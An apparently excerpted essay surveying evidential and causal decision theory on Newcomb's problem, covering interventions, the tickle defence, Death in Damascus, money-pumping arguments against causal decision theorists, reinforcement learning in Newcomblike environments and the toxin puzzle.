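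Stern's own rule differs from this one in how it treats evidence about the causal facts. His *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* illustrates the difficulty with an example of two meteorologists. Jim puts the chances of rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai at 0.8 each, and Kim puts both at 0.4. You know that one of them is right about both chances. They agree that the weather in one city has nothing to do with the air in the other. But if you see rain in New Orleans, you should trust Jim more. If you trusted them equally before, your probability of bad air in Shanghai should rise from 0.6 to about 0.67.

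An agent's own intervention can provide evidence in the same way. Schwarz gives a numerical example, which we can apply to the boxes. Suppose the agent is evenly divided between two hypotheses. On H1, there is a 90% chance that it will intervene to one-box, and independently a 90% chance that the box is full. On H2, both chances are 10%. If it intervenes to one-box, H1 becomes 90% likely, and the probability of a full box rises from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If it intervenes to two-box, the probability falls to 18%. The expected payoff is then $820,000 for intervening to one-box and $181,000 for intervening to two-box, although on each hypothesis the intervention is independent of whether the box is full. Treating acts as interventions therefore favors one-boxing here, whereas CDT recommends two-boxing.

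Stern avoids this by calculating expected value separately under each causal hypothesis, K, and then averaging. The weights are the probabilities that the agent gives the hypotheses before it acts:

Value of A = Σ Prob(K) × (expected value of do(A) if K is true).

With H1 and H2 each fixed at 50%, the values return to $500,000 and $501,000. Stern's later generalisation drops the requirement that every act be an intervention. As Gallow describes it, this version follows EDT within each causal hypothesis but ignores any evidence the act gives about which hypothesis is true. It therefore doesn't support two-boxing for the doubtful agent above. If we treat "I am intervening" and "I am not" as two causal hypotheses, with weights q and 1 − q, Stern's rule gives the same cutoff of about 0.1%. The two rules differ only if the agent treats its choice as evidence of whether it is intervening.

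Schwarz at first thought that Stern's averaging made interventions unnecessary. One hypothesis could be that the box is full and another that it is empty. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 under each, whether or not the act is an intervention. This is roughly the version of CDT that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms defended around 1980. Stern persuaded him that this version doesn't fit easily with standard causal models, which don't allow arrows that make no difference to any probability. If the box is certain to be full, the arrow from the prediction to the box is such an arrow. In *IDT again*, Schwarz concludes that a single hypothesis in a standard model has to cover both the full and the empty box. The recommendation to two-box then depends on interventions, and an agent who is confident that the predictor foresaw its decision can hardly regard that decision as an intervention.

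### Two-boxing without unpredictability

Gallow thinks that causal decision theorists never needed this assumption. He agrees that predictability matters to EDT. If an agent has some way of choosing that the predictor can't foresee, EDT recommends using it to take both boxes. But CDT weights each state that the act can't affect by its unconditional probability:

Value of A = Σ Prob(state) × (value of doing A in that state).

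The source of the act doesn't appear in this formula, so two-boxing still dominates even if S completely determines what the agent does. Gallow believes that earlier states of the world cause our free choices and make them predictable. For someone with his view, cutting the arrow from S to A is a way of calculating what the act would bring about, and it needn't describe how the agent came to act. Schwarz's first two objections therefore count against Meek and Glymour's diagnosis, but not against the ordinary argument for two-boxing.

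If Gallow is right, EDT and CDT differ on what makes an act worth choosing. His *Decision and foreknowledge* illustrates this with a choice between two boxes, left and right, that have the same contents. If a perfectly reliable predictor expected you to choose the left box, both contain $100. If it expected you to choose the right, both contain $10. EDT recommends paying up to $90 for the left box, while CDT is indifferent between the two. Gallow suggests imagining that a friend is choosing and you can see inside the boxes. Whatever you see, a friend who pays $90 for the left box is wasting the money. Your friend controls what it is reasonable for them to believe about the boxes but not what the boxes contain, and Gallow thinks that confusing the two creates an "illusion of control".

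### Choosing with foreknowledge

We can test the two diagnoses with cases in which the agent already has evidence about an effect of its choice, perhaps from a crystal ball or an oracle. Stern calls such choices exotic. Unlike a scanner, which gives the predictor information about the agent's past state, an oracle gives the agent information about its own future. The agent then knows the value of a common effect of its intervention and other causes, so the intervention can be evidence about things it doesn't influence, as with the onlooker who saw someone one-box.

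Stern borrows an example from the philosopher Nevin Climenhaga. A burglar will pick one of the 1,000 houses in your neighbourhood at random and break down its door if he needs to. Your crystal ball, which is never wrong, shows that your front door will be down tomorrow morning. You could kick it down yourself, though you would hurt your foot. If you don't, the burglar will probably be the one who breaks it down. Kicking it down would explain the broken door and lower the probability that he burgles your house to 1 in 1,000, even though it has no effect on which house he picks.

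Hitchcock's method for such cases is to suppose that the agent intervenes and then to take all the evidence into account, including the news from the crystal ball. This method recommends kicking down your door if you care enough about your belongings. Stern thinks that a causal decision theory shouldn't recommend this. He still treats the act as an intervention but changes how the agent updates. In his view, you should update on an *intervention* that breaks the door, as if it will be down for reasons unrelated to you or the burglar. Kicking the door then provides no evidence about the burglary, whose probability is 1 in 1,000 either way, so you have no reason to kick it.

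Gallow sets out how the order of the steps differs between these rules and CDT:

| Rule | Order of the steps |
|---|---|
| CDT | Update on all the evidence, then suppose the act |
| Hitchcock | Suppose the act, then update on all the evidence |
| Stern | Update on the ordinary evidence, then suppose both the act and the foreknown event |

The order makes no difference if all the evidence concerns things that the act can't affect, as it does in the standard Newcomb problem.

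Stern admits that his rule looks odd, because the crystal ball shows that the door will be down, not that it will be down for reasons independent of your choice. He defends the rule by adding a requirement to his account of genuine choice. The choice must have no cause among the factors under consideration, and it must also be evidentially irrelevant to anything the agent already has evidence about. In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, he considers supporting this requirement with the idea that every option in a genuine choice must have an equal chance. He concedes that this may be too strong, since upbringing, genes and personality seem to dispose us towards some options. He adds that readers who find such constraints too demanding may have the beginnings of a new argument against CDT.

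The rule may also be useful without oracles. Suppose a patient's lungs are already black, and his doctor is using a published causal model whose only variable for the lungs is their state after the patient decides whether to smoke. The doctor has to enter what she knows about his lungs now as if it were knowledge of the future. Stern argues that updating on an intervention is then appropriate because the patient's lungs will be black whatever he decides.

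Gallow rejects both amendments. Against Hitchcock, he describes two Christmas presents, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal, and at the outset you are equally likely to have either. You have a sticker to put on one of the presents, and an oracle tells you that the present with the sticker will contain the toy. On Hitchcock's method, you first suppose that you put the sticker on a given present and then add the oracle's news, which makes it certain that the toy is in that present. The method therefore recommends putting the sticker on your own present, as does EDT. CDT ranks the two options equally, because the sticker doesn't change what is inside either present.

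Gallow argues against Stern using the case of a smoker. Smoking causes lung cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle says that your lungs will blacken. Stern thinks you may as well enjoy the cigarettes, since your lungs will blacken no matter what you do. Gallow adds the stipulation that almost nothing except smoking blackens lungs. Then you know that your lungs will blacken, but not that they will do so *no matter what you do*. If a friend heard the prophecy, smoked and died of cancer, we would say that smoking killed them. And if you found yourself refusing the cigarettes, you would have good reason to doubt the oracle.

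His simplest example is a choice between $1 and $100, after an oracle has said that the agent will be $100 richer in ten minutes. Stern's rule holds the oracle's statement fixed for both options, so under the rule taking $1 is as good as taking $100. This is a serious problem for the rule, because the agent's choice determines whether the statement is true.

The sticker example also counts against Meek and Glymour. Even if your decision about where to put the sticker is an intervention that nothing in your past caused, EDT still favours your own present and CDT is still indifferent. The theories can therefore disagree even when both sides accept that an intervention occurs.

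### Why one-boxers end up richer

If the dispute is about what makes an act worth choosing, the evidential theorist can point to the results. Suppose that 10,000 people one-box and 10,000 two-box, with r = 0.99:

| | Box full | Box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 9,900 get $1,000,000 | 100 get $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 100 get $1,001,000 | 9,900 get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. If two-boxing is the rational way to get money, two-boxers shouldn't end up with so much less of it. The predictor doesn't reward or penalize anyone for their reasons, and everyone knows in advance that two-boxers will get less on average.

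Adam Elga's *Newcomb University* makes the same argument with the brain-scanning outlets. Its fictional Professor Causey keeps putting his finger in them and has never known anyone to hear the pleasant tune or get the stronger shock. New students leave the outlets alone, and he thinks this is because they haven't taken his course on causal decision theory. Cats avoid the outlets after being shocked once. A visitor, Ms. Neutra, remarks that the only people getting shocked are the experts in avoiding shocks.

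The causal theorist replies that these comparisons mix people who had different opportunities. In each column of the table above, two-boxers got $1,000 more than one-boxers whose box had the same contents. Most two-boxers faced an empty box and would have got nothing by one-boxing. Similarly, when Causey reaches an outlet, it is usually already set to a program that will shock him whatever he does, so he takes the milder shock. If an experimenter assigned acts by tossing a coin after the scan, two-boxers would get $1,000 more on average than one-boxers. Arif Ahmed, who defends one-boxing, disputes the causal theorist's account of which outcomes are available to an agent.

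Elga also notes that Causey would do well to become someone who leaves the outlets alone, or to find a job elsewhere. A causal decision theorist can accept both points, since changing oneself before the scan can affect the prediction but touching an outlet afterwards can't.

The second half of the dialogue presents a case against EDT. Last week, a scanner in the ceiling predicted whether Professor Evidentia would give Neutra an electric shock today. If it predicted that she wouldn't, it had Neutra given twenty equally painful shocks that week. Evidentia wants Neutra to have suffered as few shocks as possible. If the scanner is right 99% of the time, the expected total is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 21 = 1.2 shocks if Evidentia shocks her now, and 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 0 = 19.8 if she doesn't. Because the expected total is lower if she shocks Neutra, Evidentia prepares to fire a stun gun at her.

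Neutra remembers whether she received the shocks last week, and she doesn't want another. When she tries to tell Evidentia what happened, Evidentia covers her ears, because either answer would persuade her that one more shock is pointless. If Evidentia were persuaded, the scanner would probably have predicted that she would hold back, and Neutra would have received the twenty shocks. Lewis had this sort of conduct in mind when he accused one-boxers of "an irrational policy of managing the news".

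Neutra decides that both professors are irrational, but the professors point out that their choices have the same structure, so anyone who thinks Causey should leave the outlets alone should also think Evidentia should fire. Elga agrees with them. He suspects that irrelevant details mislead our intuitions in at least one of the cases. For example, the outlets look like ordinary outlets, and it is hard to forget that Neutra knows what happened to her. He argues that defending either theory requires both an attractive argument for its answer and an explanation of why the opposite answer is so tempting.

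The causal theorist can appeal to Gallow's illusion of control. The evidential theorist can reply that we are judging Evidentia by information she doesn't have. The evidential theorist can also reply that she might be able to sense in herself whatever the scanner used to predict her choice. In that case, firing the stun gun would give her no further evidence about last week, and EDT would also recommend putting it down.

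## Deliberation by an agent who can observe its own state

The suggestion that Evidentia might sense what the scanner read is an example of the tickle defence of EDT. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) explains the name with an agent who feels a tickle in the left little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once the agent has felt the tickle, or noticed its absence, its act is no further evidence about the money, so EDT recommends two-boxing.

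Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey developed the defence in the early 1980s. They wanted to show that EDT's recommendations could fit the causal facts without any change to the theory, provided the agent thought carefully about its own state of mind.

### What the agent learns from knowing S

The agent doesn't have to sense the contents of the box. It is enough to know the internal state, S, that the scanner read. Suppose that half of all agents are in a one-boxing state and half in a two-boxing state, that acts follow S 95% of the time, and that the scan reads S correctly 99% of the time. The scan accuracy is then

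r = 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941.

The table shows how EDT values the two acts before and after the agent learns its state.

| What the agent knows | Chance of the million if it one-boxes | Chance if it two-boxes | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about S | 0.941 | 0.059 | $941,000 | $60,000 |
| It is in a one-boxing state | 0.99 | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
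| It is in a two-boxing state | 0.01 | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

An agent that knows it was in a one-boxing state can still take both boxes, as 5% of such agents do. The predictor did not see this late change, so the change does not affect what is in the box. The state S screens off the act from the prediction, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more in either state.

However, EDT recommends two-boxing only if the agent's knowledge of S is almost perfect. Suppose the agent is only 99% sure that it is in a one-boxing state. Two-boxing would be evidence that it misjudged its state, and should lower its confidence to about 84%. One-boxing would raise it to 99.9%. EDT values one-boxing at about $989,000 and two-boxing at about $833,000, so it still recommends one-boxing. With these figures, EDT switches to two-boxing only when the agent thinks the chance that it is wrong about its state is below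 about 1 in 18,500.

Doubt of this size is hard to avoid if the scan reads something the agent can't introspect. The agent may know exactly how tempted it feels and how convincing it finds each argument, while the scanner measures neural activity that affects the choice without showing up in any feeling. Among agents who feel the same, some will be in one state and some in the other, so the act is still evidence about which state the scanner found.

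The defence also fails if S fixes the act completely, as Joyce's definition of a Newcomb problem requires. An agent with any doubt about its state would then have to treat two-boxing as proof that it had been in a two-boxing state. EDT would therefore recommend one-boxing, just as it would if the agent had never introspected. An agent with no doubt would know which act it was going to perform. The other act would have probability zero, so the chance of the million given that act would be undefined under the usual definition of conditional probability.

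Some philosophers doubt that a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to its own acts. If you can win $5,000 by betting that you will take both boxes, for example, you have a new reason to take them, so the odds you would accept may not measure any belief you already had. But someone who has watched themselves give in to the same temptation many times seems to have good evidence about what they will do next. Leonard Savage's framework, which economists usually adopt, assigns probabilities to states of the world but not to acts, while Jeffrey's theory assigns them to both. Huttegger leaves this dispute aside and assumes that probabilities for one's own acts make sense. EDT could perhaps do without them in the simplest cases by taking the chance of the million given each act from the predictor's record. The models of deliberation below need them, because they track how the agent's expectation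 of its own choice changes.

### Metatickles

Eells argued that a proposition describing a rational agent's own beliefs and desires can always serve as a tickle for that agent. He called this proposition a metatickle. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, illustrates the idea with an imaginary gene that causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. Smokers are more likely than others to have the gene, so a simple application of EDT recommends abstaining. But if the gene affects smoking only by making people enjoy it, then among people who enjoy it equally, smokers are no more likely to have the gene than abstainers. So for someone who knows how much they like cigarettes, smoking one gives no further evidence about the gene.

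The general argument has three steps. Let T describe the agent's beliefs and desires, and let C be the common cause of the act and the state the agent cares about. Eells assumes that C can influence a rational agent's act only through T:

Prob(A | T & C) = Prob(A | T & not-C).

Independence is symmetric, so once the agent knows T, its act is no evidence about C or about anything correlated with the act only because of C. In the scanner's graph, C is the internal state and the prediction depends on it, so an agent that knows T should take both boxes.

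This assumption is more plausible for the gene than for a scanner. Two people can have the same beliefs about the boxes and the same desire for money, and still choose differently because one follows EDT and the other CDT. They differ in their decision procedure, D, which T doesn't describe. Eells dealt with this by supposing the agent believes that the common cause doesn't significantly influence its decision rule. But a scanner may be accurate because it detects which rule the agent follows. If the agent adds D to what it knows about itself, it can work out its own act, and the probability of the act it won't perform is again zero.

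Jeffrey's version doesn't need a common cause. He held that people act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation, when they are nearly certain what they will do. By then they know almost as much about the prediction as they will after acting, so the act gives them almost no further evidence about it. Neither he nor Eells explained in enough detail how an agent gets from its initial beliefs to its final ones, and how it does so affects which act it chooses.

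### Deliberation as a process

Brian Skyrms modeled this kind of deliberation in 1982. Let x be the agent's current probability that it will end up two-boxing. If two-boxing now has the higher expected value, x rises. If one-boxing does, x falls, and if they are tied, x does not change. As x changes, the agent learns something about what the predictor probably foresaw, which can change the expected values and move x again.

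EDT favours one-boxing whenever the chance of the million given one-boxing exceeds the chance given two-boxing by more than 0.001, because $1,000 is a thousandth of $1,000,000. The result therefore depends on whether this gap stays above 0.001 during deliberation. If the two chances stay at 0.941 and 0.059, x falls to zero and the agent one-boxes.

Skyrms instead assumed that the gap closes as the agent becomes certain of either act, to express Eells's idea that self-knowledge removes the correlation. Suppose the gap is 0.882 when x is one half and shrinks in proportion to x(1 − x). It then equals 0.001 when x is about 0.0003 or 0.9997. An agent that starts between these points drifts down to 0.0003 and stays there. Only an agent that starts out more than 99.97% sure of two-boxing ends up two-boxing. Every other agent ends up almost certain to take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free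 of those nagging Eellsian doubts". So the tickle defence doesn't bring EDT into line with CDT in this model.

Eells replied that agents often feel some urgency to decide, which would end such indecision. Huttegger objects that this urgency is not part of EDT, so an agent that relies on it is following a new theory. He keeps Skyrms's rule for x and changes the other assumption. In his model, the gap closes because the agent keeps learning about its own attitudes, whatever it currently expects to do.

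An agent that starts undecided may lean towards one-boxing at first, but the gap shrinks as it deliberates. Once the gap falls below 0.001, two-boxing has the higher expected value, and x stops falling and rises to 1. Skyrms's agent would have stopped when the two acts were tied. Huttegger asks why a rational agent should stop there, since the remaining correlation means that it may still have something to learn. Even a small further step towards independence would break the tie in favour of two-boxing. The speed of the process doesn't affect which act the agent finally chooses, but whether it ends up expecting an empty box depends on further assumptions.

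David Lewis had already objected that the tickle defence works only for a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge. People may not know exactly how strong their desires are, or may act on something other than their beliefs and desires, but they still need a decision theory. Huttegger replies that CDT is demanding too, since it requires the agent to weigh every relevant causal hypothesis, and that we should compare the best version of each theory. Following Robert Stalnaker, he adds that an agent's access to its beliefs needn't be conscious or easy to put into words.

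But Huttegger agrees that deliberation can fail to remove the correlation if the agent believes that the predictor knows more than it does about how it makes decisions. He says that such an agent lacks "integrity", because it expects hidden factors, as well as its reasons, to influence its choice. He thinks a causal decision theorist in this position is also uncomfortable, and may choose correctly for the wrong reasons. This fairly describes an agent facing a scanner that reads states the agent can't introspect, so EDT and CDT can still disagree in that case.

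### Whether real cases are ever Newcomb problems

José Luis Bermúdez uses similar reasoning to argue that nobody ever faces a real Newcomb problem. According to Gallow, Bermúdez counts a decision as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT recommend different acts. Bermúdez says that in realistic cases people can obtain all the readily available information about the prediction before they choose, so the act provides no further evidence about it and the two theories agree. Eells had used the same point to defend EDT.

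Many real choices seem to be candidates for cases where evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) disagree. A person who votes gains evidence that like-minded people are voting too, though one vote almost never changes the result. A Calvinist who resists temptation gains evidence of being among the saved, though in Calvinist doctrine God decided long ago who would be saved. Bermúdez accepts that people make these choices but denies that EDT and CDT disagree about them.

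Whether he is right depends on how much people can find out about their own states. Even with a predictor that is right only 60% of the time, EDT would recommend two-boxing only if the agent's self-knowledge removed more than 99.5% of the gap between the chance of the million given one-boxing and the chance given two-boxing. People may sometimes know themselves that well, but it isn't obvious that they usually do, especially when the predictor has used a measurement they can't make.

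### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist who learns which way it is leaning has no reason to reconsider, because two-boxing is better under either prediction. Some other predictors make the agent regret whatever it decides. In a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978, you meet Death in Damascus, and he tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay or flee to Aleppo. He has already written down the city where he predicts you will be, and he is seldom wrong. Khan makes fleeing cost one unit and gives survival a value of ten:

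| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

If Death is right 99% of the time, EDT values staying at 0.1 and fleeing at −0.9. You will probably die either way, so you may as well save the cost of the journey.

Under CDT, the value of each option depends on p, your present probability that Death will go to Aleppo. Staying is worth 10p, and fleeing is worth 9(1 − p) − p, or 9 − 10p, so staying is better if p is above 0.45. But once you settle on either option, the other becomes better. If you settle on staying, p drops to 0.01, and fleeing is worth 8.9 against 0.1 for staying. If you settle on fleeing, p rises to 0.99, and staying is worth 9.9 against −0.9 for fleeing.

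A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent who is certain of having made it. Two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, and one-boxing isn't. In the Death in Damascus problem, neither staying nor fleeing is ratifiable. Gibbard and Harper accepted that causal decision theory leaves the agent unstable in this case.

Later causal decision theorists, including Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, let the agent keep deliberating until the two acts are equally good. That happens when p is 0.45. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the agent must then give fleeing a probability x such that

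0.99x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.45,

so x is about 0.449. (Khan gives 0.474, which doesn't follow from the payoffs in the table.) If the agent has a suitable chance device, it can carry out this mixture, and the mixture is the only ratifiable choice.

Khan shows that Huttegger's way of reconciling EDT with CDT doesn't work in Death in Damascus. For EDT, the two acts are tied when the chance of Death being in Aleppo if you stay and the chance if you flee add up to 0.9. The most direct way for deliberation to remove the correlation is to move both chances towards their average, which leaves their sum unchanged. If the chances start at 0.01 and 0.99, their sum is 1, and the agent ends up certain to stay. If the sum starts below 0.9, the agent ends up certain to flee. In Newcomb's problem, the tie depends on the difference between the chances, which deliberation reduces to zero, so the starting point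 doesn't affect the choice. To reach Joyce's mixture, deliberation would have to follow a less direct path at exactly the right speed, which Khan finds forced.

### Picking, and a coin the scan cannot read

An agent without a chance device still has to go to one of the two cities. Joyce says that when deliberation ends in a tie, the agent should simply pick, by which he means select through an arbitrary process that doesn't respond to differences in value. An agent that notices it is picking Damascus may come to think Aleppo would be better, but it no longer reconsiders, because it has stopped choosing for reasons.

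Gallow tests this answer with two vials, one containing poison and the other water. The evil genius put the poison in whichever vial she predicted you would drink, and she is right 60% of the time. For a trivial sum, you can let a coin decide instead. She can predict whether you will use the coin but not how it will land. If she expected you to use it, she placed the poison at random. Using the coin gives you a 50% chance of living, compared with 40% if you pick for yourself.

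CDT nevertheless rules out paying for the coin if your options are the left vial, the right vial and the coin. When you are equally likely to pick either vial, each seems 50% likely to contain the poison, so each is as safe as the coin and slightly cheaper. CDT does recommend paying if you first choose between using the coin and picking a vial later, because it then treats your later pick like any other future event, and that pick will probably lead to the poison. Joyce suggests that people who want to pay in the original case are confusing it with this second one.

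Gallow sees no reason why the two cases should differ. In both, rational deliberation ends by handing over to an arbitrary process that is 60% likely to kill you. Whether the pick comes immediately afterwards or after another decision makes little difference. His objection seems right to me, because an agent that knows it is about to pick, and that the scan has probably foreseen the result, has a good reason to let something else decide.

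Arif Ahmed used a similar offer against CDT in 2014, in a version of the Damascus story with no travel costs. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* sets out the calculation. Survival is worth 10, death is worth 0, and a merchant sells the result of a fair coin toss that Death can't predict. Whatever you believe about Death's plans, the causal values of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one city is worth 5 or more. Buying the coin is worth 5 minus its price, so CDT never recommends it. Under EDT, each city is worth only 0.1 if Death is right 99% of the time, so EDT recommends buying the coin at any price below 4.9.

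Lu defends CDT by arguing that the story is incomplete until someone explains how Death can predict everything except the coin, and that the coin's appeal fades when we consider possible explanations. A scanner offers a fairly simple explanation. It can read your plan to toss a coin because the plan is part of your internal state at the time of the scan. The result of the toss isn't, so the scan can't reveal which city you will go to, and this is why the coin is valuable.

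### Making causal decision theorists pay

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a predictor of this kind who sells boxes. She offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. She has already put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so a box that the buyer takes contains the money a quarter of the time. Buying a box therefore loses $0.25 on average, so EDT recommends buying neither.

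CDT recommends buying a box. The seller can have predicted the purchase of at most one box, so at least one of them contains $3. The buyer must therefore think that at least one of the boxes is at least 50% likely to be full, and buying that box has a causal expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Once he has paid for it, he expects it to be empty.

The seller doesn't need to be nearly so accurate. At 60%, she could put $2.25 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer would expect to gain at least $0.125 but would lose $0.10 on average.

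A causal decision theorist may answer that average losses prove little, since the dispute is about which expectations should guide choice. Abram Demski's post *Dutch-Booking CDT* shows how to make the loss certain with two bets, one placed with the act and one just after it. In the example with even priors, the agent two-boxes and can at the same time pay $0.45 for a ticket worth $1 if the million is in the box. The agent values the ticket at $0.50, because under CDT it ignores the evidence from its act. A moment later, it thinks the million is only 5.9% likely to be there and will sell the ticket for $0.10. But an agent that foresaw the second offer might refuse the first.

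Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this difficulty by adding an earlier decision. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer will face the two boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, and on Monday he treats his future purchase as he would anyone else's behaviour, so he pays. He loses $0.20 for certain, though he could have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

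One reply is that the buyer could make himself unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that people are often predictable even when this puts them at a disadvantage. For example, an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller knows its source code, she can predict its choice exactly. Under CDT, tossing a coin is never strictly better than buying the better-looking box, so CDT doesn't require the buyer to randomise even when he has a coin.

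The seller can also penalise randomising. Suppose she watches the buyer's brain while he chooses and empties both boxes if she detects him counting out a rhyme to decide. Randomising would then cause him to lose his dollar, so CDT recommends against it, and he goes back to choosing a box that is probably empty. Looking for a ratifiable option doesn't help either. If the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts randomising, a buyer who has decided to randomise would rather buy nothing, while one who has decided to buy nothing expects both boxes to be full and would rather buy one.

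The buyer might instead defend his change of mind between Monday and Tuesday, since decision theories often give different advice at different times. In Newcomb's problem, CDT's advice changes for a good reason, because the scan ends the agent's influence over the million. The buyer has no such reason, because the seller has already made her prediction by Monday and he learns nothing new about the boxes before Tuesday. His evaluation changes only because Tuesday's choice is now the one he is making.

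In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz prefers a version of CDT in which the chosen act must have the highest expected value at the time of choice, and he rejects the assumption that CDT should use the buyer's beliefs from before deliberation. The buyer can't rationally settle on either box, or on buying nothing, so he should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, a buyer who ends up taking a box at random gains $0.50 on average, which is more than a follower of EDT gets, and he has no reason to pay on Monday. If the seller can foresee it, even indecision is unstable. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is then intuitively better, though he can understand the view that rationality doesn't settle what to do.

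Schwarz's reply works well if the seller can't tell how the buyer breaks ties. But if a scanner can detect this, his version of CDT no longer gives the buyer a clear reason to refuse the boxes.

Schwarz finds a case of Gallow's more puzzling. You take one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next in the cycle. The predictor put $0 in the box she expected you to end up with, $100 in the next one and −$100 in the one before. Suppose you take A. If you expect to keep it, you should think that A contains $0 and B contains $100. If you expect to swap, you should think that A contains −$100 and B contains $0. Either way, B seems to be worth $100 more, so according to CDT you should pay $60 for it. The box you end up with will then probably contain $0, leaving you $60 poorer. Schwarz compares this to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor gives a worse first box to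 people she expects to swap than to people she expects to keep theirs.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider changing CDT so that the buyer uses a range of probabilities and judges each option by its worst case. Since either box might well be empty, he would buy neither. He would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is $1,000 better under every probability. This compromise is attractive for a causal decision theorist, but it means giving up the idea that a rational agent always has one definite probability for each possibility.

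### Learning when the environment responds to the policy

An agent might learn what to do by trial and error instead of working it out. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies algorithms that estimate the value of each action from the rewards it has brought and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In the usual model, a Markov decision process, rewards depend on the agent's situation and its action. In a Newcomblike decision process, they can also depend directly on its policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. For example, if drivers know that a type of self-driving car is cautious, they may cut in front of it more often, even when it happens to be driving aggressively.

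In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the policy but can't foresee each random choice. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty, and two-boxing adds 5. For any fixed policy, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing. But the policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, which is highest when the agent always one-boxes.

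Bell and colleagues prove that, if the learner's estimates become accurate and in the long run it almost always takes the action with the highest estimate, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it uses is the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. If some other action were better, the learner would eventually discover this and move away. In their Newcomb problem, the only ratifiable policy is to two-box every time, which earns 5 instead of the 10 from one-boxing every time. The proof requires accurate estimates even for actions the learner has almost abandoned. A learner that stops trying two-boxing early enough could settle on one-boxing.

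They also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy, but the learner may not reach it. In a Damascus problem with equal payoffs, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city with probability 1/2. A learner that nearly always takes the action it currently rates best can't converge to this. In simulations of a version with unequal payoffs, learners that favour better actions more gradually did converge, as long as they became stricter slowly enough. They ended up going to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which is both ratifiable and optimal in that version. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which even these learners almost surely never settle, because learning pushes them away from the only ratifiable policy when they are near it. Bell and colleagues suspect the same happens in rock-paper-scissors against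 an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, when the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. Their simulations support this, but they have not proved it.

The result for Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor reads. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor foresees each act with a fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. In the running example, a learner that tried both acts would then earn far more on average by one-boxing, because the predictor would foresee its experiments too. The same kind of algorithm would learn to one-box if the scan revealed each act in advance, but to two-box if the scan revealed only the policy and the learner kept experimenting.

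## Choosing a disposition before the scan

An agent that will face the scanner only once can't improve its policy over many rounds, as a learning algorithm can. But if the scan hasn't happened yet, the agent can try to change its internal state, S. Changing S before the scan changes the prediction, and under CDT this effect counts like any other.

Suppose the agent can choose today which state it will be in when the predictor scans it next week, and will then act as that state disposes it to. A one-boxing state yields $990,000 on average and a two-boxing state $11,000, the same values EDT assigned to the acts themselves. CDT also assigns these values to the states, because the payoffs are effects of the agent's choice between them. Becoming a one-boxer is therefore worth $979,000 more than becoming a two-boxer, and CDT recommends paying any smaller sum for a reliable way to do it.

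The philosopher Simon Burgess divides Newcomb's problem into two stages, the first of which ends when the predictor has gathered the information it will use. During the first stage, the agent can still influence whether the million goes into the box, and Burgess says it should commit to one-boxing. In the second, he thinks the evidence the agent actually has supports two-boxing. *Two-boxing is irrational* instead divides the problem when the agent first forms a view of what it will do. The two points can differ, because someone may be scanned while still undecided or may have decided years earlier. Under CDT, only Burgess's dividing point matters, because it is when the agent loses its influence over what is in the box.

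CDT's advice depends on when the predictor scans the agent. Suppose an agent can rewrite its decision procedure on Monday. One predictor scanned it on Sunday, and another, equally accurate, will scan it on Tuesday. Becoming a one-boxer can affect only the second prediction. Under CDT, the agent should therefore make itself one-box with the second predictor and keep two-boxing with the first, even if the two pairs of boxes look identical.

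An agent that can't rewrite itself could sign a contract before the scan, promising to give away $2,000 if it two-boxes. When it reaches the boxes, taking the extra $1,000 will cost it $2,000, so CDT will recommend one-boxing, and a good scanner will predict this. But the contract changes the payoffs, so the agent no longer faces Newcomb's problem when it chooses. Without a contract, it has to intend to leave $1,000 behind while knowing that, by its own standards, it will have no reason to.

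### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which you have to form an intention of this kind. An eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but has no lasting effects. A brain scanner, which you trust completely, will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before you are due to drink. You will then be free to change your mind.

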